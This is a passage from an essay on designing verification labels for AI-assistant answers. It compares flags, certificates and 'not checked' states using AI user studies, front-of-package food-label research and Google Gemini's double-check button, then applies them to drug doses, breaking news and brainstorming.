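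Zhang and colleagues warn that breaking news and new hypotheses may look unverified only because they are new. Oral histories, indigenous knowledge and material in languages with little online text would also tend to look unverified, and readers may take "unverified" to mean "untrue".

In the same test, the amount of evidence alone separated true answers from false ones no better than chance, scoring 0.47 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions.

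This objection is largely to the checker, so it applies to flags too. A flag scheme using the same score might put an "unsupported" warning on an oral history, which would be worse than leaving it unmarked. But certificates add a problem of their own, because a developer who advertises a high share of certified sentences has a reason to steer the assistant towards safe, well-documented claims.

### Colouring every phrase

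If flags alone and certificates alone both lead towards a combination, designers must next decide how much to mark. In two experiments, Do and colleagues asked 208 IBM employees to rate answers that contained deliberate errors, and gave them a source text they could assume was accurate. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale for the displays that marked whole phrases.

| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
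|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Doubtful phrases only | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Every phrase | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |

Both kinds of marking raised trust, and the difference between their effects could be due to chance. Colouring every phrase made checking significantly easier than plain text in the first experiment but not in the second. The clearest result was that people in the second experiment preferred colouring every phrase to all the other designs. Colouring every word, or giving each word a numerical score, made answers harder to check in that experiment.

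About half of the first answer was wrong, but most participants had already noticed errors, and their trust rose when the marks matched what they had noticed. The few who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less. Do and colleagues did not measure whether people judged individual statements correctly. Spatharioti and colleagues measured decisions and found about the same benefit from red marks alone as from red and green marks together.

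### Grades on food

Food researchers have compared certificates alone with flags alone, a comparison that is missing for AI answers. In *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had 5,636 American adults spend about $35 in a simulated online supermarket. One group saw only positive labels, which gave healthier products one to three stars. Another saw only "High In" warnings, and another saw both kinds of label. Other groups saw either a box rating three nutrients as low, medium or high, or a five-step grade on every product in the colours of Nutri-Score, the European label that runs from a green A to a red E.

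The table compares these groups with the one that saw only positive labels, whose purchases scored 58.5 out of 100 for healthfulness.

| Labels | Change in healthfulness | Change in items high in sugar, sodium or saturated fat |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | +0.36 | −0.39 |
| Positive labels and warnings | +0.54 | −0.47 |
| Low, medium or high | −0.04 | +0.11 |
| Five-step grade | +2.42 | −0.43 |

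Only the five-step grade clearly improved overall healthfulness. Warnings did about as well as positive labels on that measure but were better at steering people away from the products they marked. The comparison somewhat favours the grade, because the grade rated overall healthfulness, the main outcome, while the warnings covered only three nutrients. Every group saw labels, so the experiment also can't show whether the positive labels helped.

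If every product carries a grade, readers can't misinterpret a missing label. But a checker that has examined only half of an assistant's statements cannot honestly grade the rest, and giving them a middle colour would wrongly suggest that they had been checked and found mediocre.

### The FDA's box and the health halo

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a compulsory box on the front of most packaged foods, rating saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as "Low" (5% or less of the recommended daily limit per serving), "Med" or "High" (20% or more). The agency's *Food labeling front of package nutrition information* (Federal Register, 2025) reports an experiment with 9,200 adults. Of those using the box, 95% identified the healthiest of three nutrient profiles and 92% the least healthy. Labels that listed only the "high" nutrients performed worst.

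Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA*, reached a different conclusion in a study of 13,929 adults. Separate warnings on the packet for each nutrient present at a high level made people 13.0 percentage points less likely to choose an unhealthy snack than no label did. The FDA's box reduced such choices by 5.3 points.

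The researchers suggest several reasons for the conflict. One is that the FDA never told participants that warnings would appear only on products high in one of the nutrients. Those participants had to guess what a missing warning meant. Lemmon and colleagues explained each scheme before most of their tasks. But separate warnings also did best in a shopping task that came before the explanation, so it wasn't the only reason for their success.

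Mixing good and bad ratings also made sweets seem healthier. On a seven-point scale of healthfulness, people rated sweets at 1.86 with no label, 2.10 with separate warnings and 2.39 with the FDA's box. A version of the box with "High" in red raised the rating to 2.83. Jennifer Falbe, one of the researchers, says in UC Davis' *New Research Suggests FDA Should Consider Redesign of Proposed Nutrition Labels* that two "lows" beside one "high" may create a false health halo. *Front-of-pack labeling and perceived nutritional quality in adults* reports that Nutri-Score may also reinforce halos for some products, though its participants were mostly young, well-educated women.

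Similarly, ticks on the accurate sentences about ibuprofen and blood pressure in an AI answer might make the flag on the advice about three days look like a minor reservation. A designer can reduce that risk by making the flag much more prominent than the ticks and never combining flag and ticks into one score for the whole answer.

Evidence from American shoppers will not settle the choice between flags and certificates soon. Food Engineering's *FDA Could Finalize Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Rule in Spring 2026* (2025) reported the agency's target date, but the rule was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Mayne's *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026). Nestle (2026), a nutrition scholar, reports talk of adding green, yellow and red lights. The government has also just proposed a definition of ultra-processed food, which is for research only at present but could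 lead to warnings on packets, according to ABC News' *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026). Even after a final rule on the nutrition box takes effect, large companies would have three years to comply under the FDA's (2025) timetable.

### Google's double-check button

Google built something close to a three-state scheme into its Gemini assistant. A "double-check" button compares an answer with search results and highlights it in the same green and orange that Li and Aral tested. Google's help page says the tool skips some content, such as code and tables. The Day After AI's *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations* lists "no highlight" as a third possible result. It is unclear whether Gemini still offers the button in December 2026.

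The design has another weakness besides using orange for both contradicted and unsupported statements: its third state is shown only by the absence of colour. The tool skips tables, and readers have to know this to avoid assuming that an uncoloured table has passed the check.

### Do readers keep three states apart?

None of the experiments on AI answers described here included an announced "not checked" state. The best evidence still comes from research on headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, but 16% of participants still thought someone had verified the unstamped headlines.

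A scheme can still outperform flags with that much confusion. Suppose L is 20k and 16% of readers treat "not checked" as a pass. Their cost rises from 762.5k to 1,262.5k, which brings the average across all readers to 842.5k, still below the 1,000k under flags. The opposite mistake, treating "not checked" as a reason to recheck, can hurt readers with little at stake. If L is 5k, it raises a reader's cost from 362.5k to 612.5k, which is more than it would be with no marks at all.

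Colours can make the confusion worse. In focus groups described in the FDA's proposal, people struggled with labels that covered both nutrients to limit and nutrients to get enough of, because red could mean a high amount of the first or a low amount of the second. Using green for both "matches the source" and "most experts agree" in an AI assistant would risk the same confusion. Words such as "not checked" are safer than a third colour.

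The label should also be rare enough for readers to notice. If a checker covers only 10% of an answer, marking the other 90% "not checked" would make the label as easy to ignore as the disclaimer on supplements. A single line at the top, such as "Only the marked sentences have been checked", would give readers the same information.

### Drug dosage, breaking news and brainstorming

The right display also depends on the task. Certificates suit questions about maximum drug doses, because an error can do serious harm and an official leaflet can answer most of these questions. In the worked example, 2.3% of certified statements are false, so even these are worth rechecking if L is more than about 44 times k. In that case, the most useful part of the certificate is a link to the exact passage in the leaflet, which makes rechecking quicker. The assistant should still flag a dose that contradicts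 the leaflet, and label the sentence about paracetamol "not checked".

With breaking news, a missing flag means very little because the checker has had no time to look. Certificates will rarely cover the events themselves and will tend to go to background facts settled long before. If 30% of early reports are wrong, rechecking an unexamined one is worthwhile when L is more than 3.3 times k. The ratio is well above that for someone deciding whether to leave home during a flood, but may be below it for someone who is merely curious. The most practical display is probably a single notice that most of the answer is unconfirmed, with certificates for who reported what and when, and flags where reports conflict.

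In brainstorming, a false idea usually does little harm because the user expects to discard most of the list. Do and colleagues point out that factuality scores are less useful here because nobody expects the ideas to match a source. Certificates would go to the most familiar suggestions and make the original ones look inferior. One "speculative" notice for the whole list is enough, plus a flag on any idea that rests on a factual mistake, such as the belief that lisinopril is a painkiller. But if a researcher decides to build a grant application on the hypothesis about gut bacteria, an invented reference could waste months of work. At that point, it is worth certifying that the cited paper exists and proposes what the assistant says it does.
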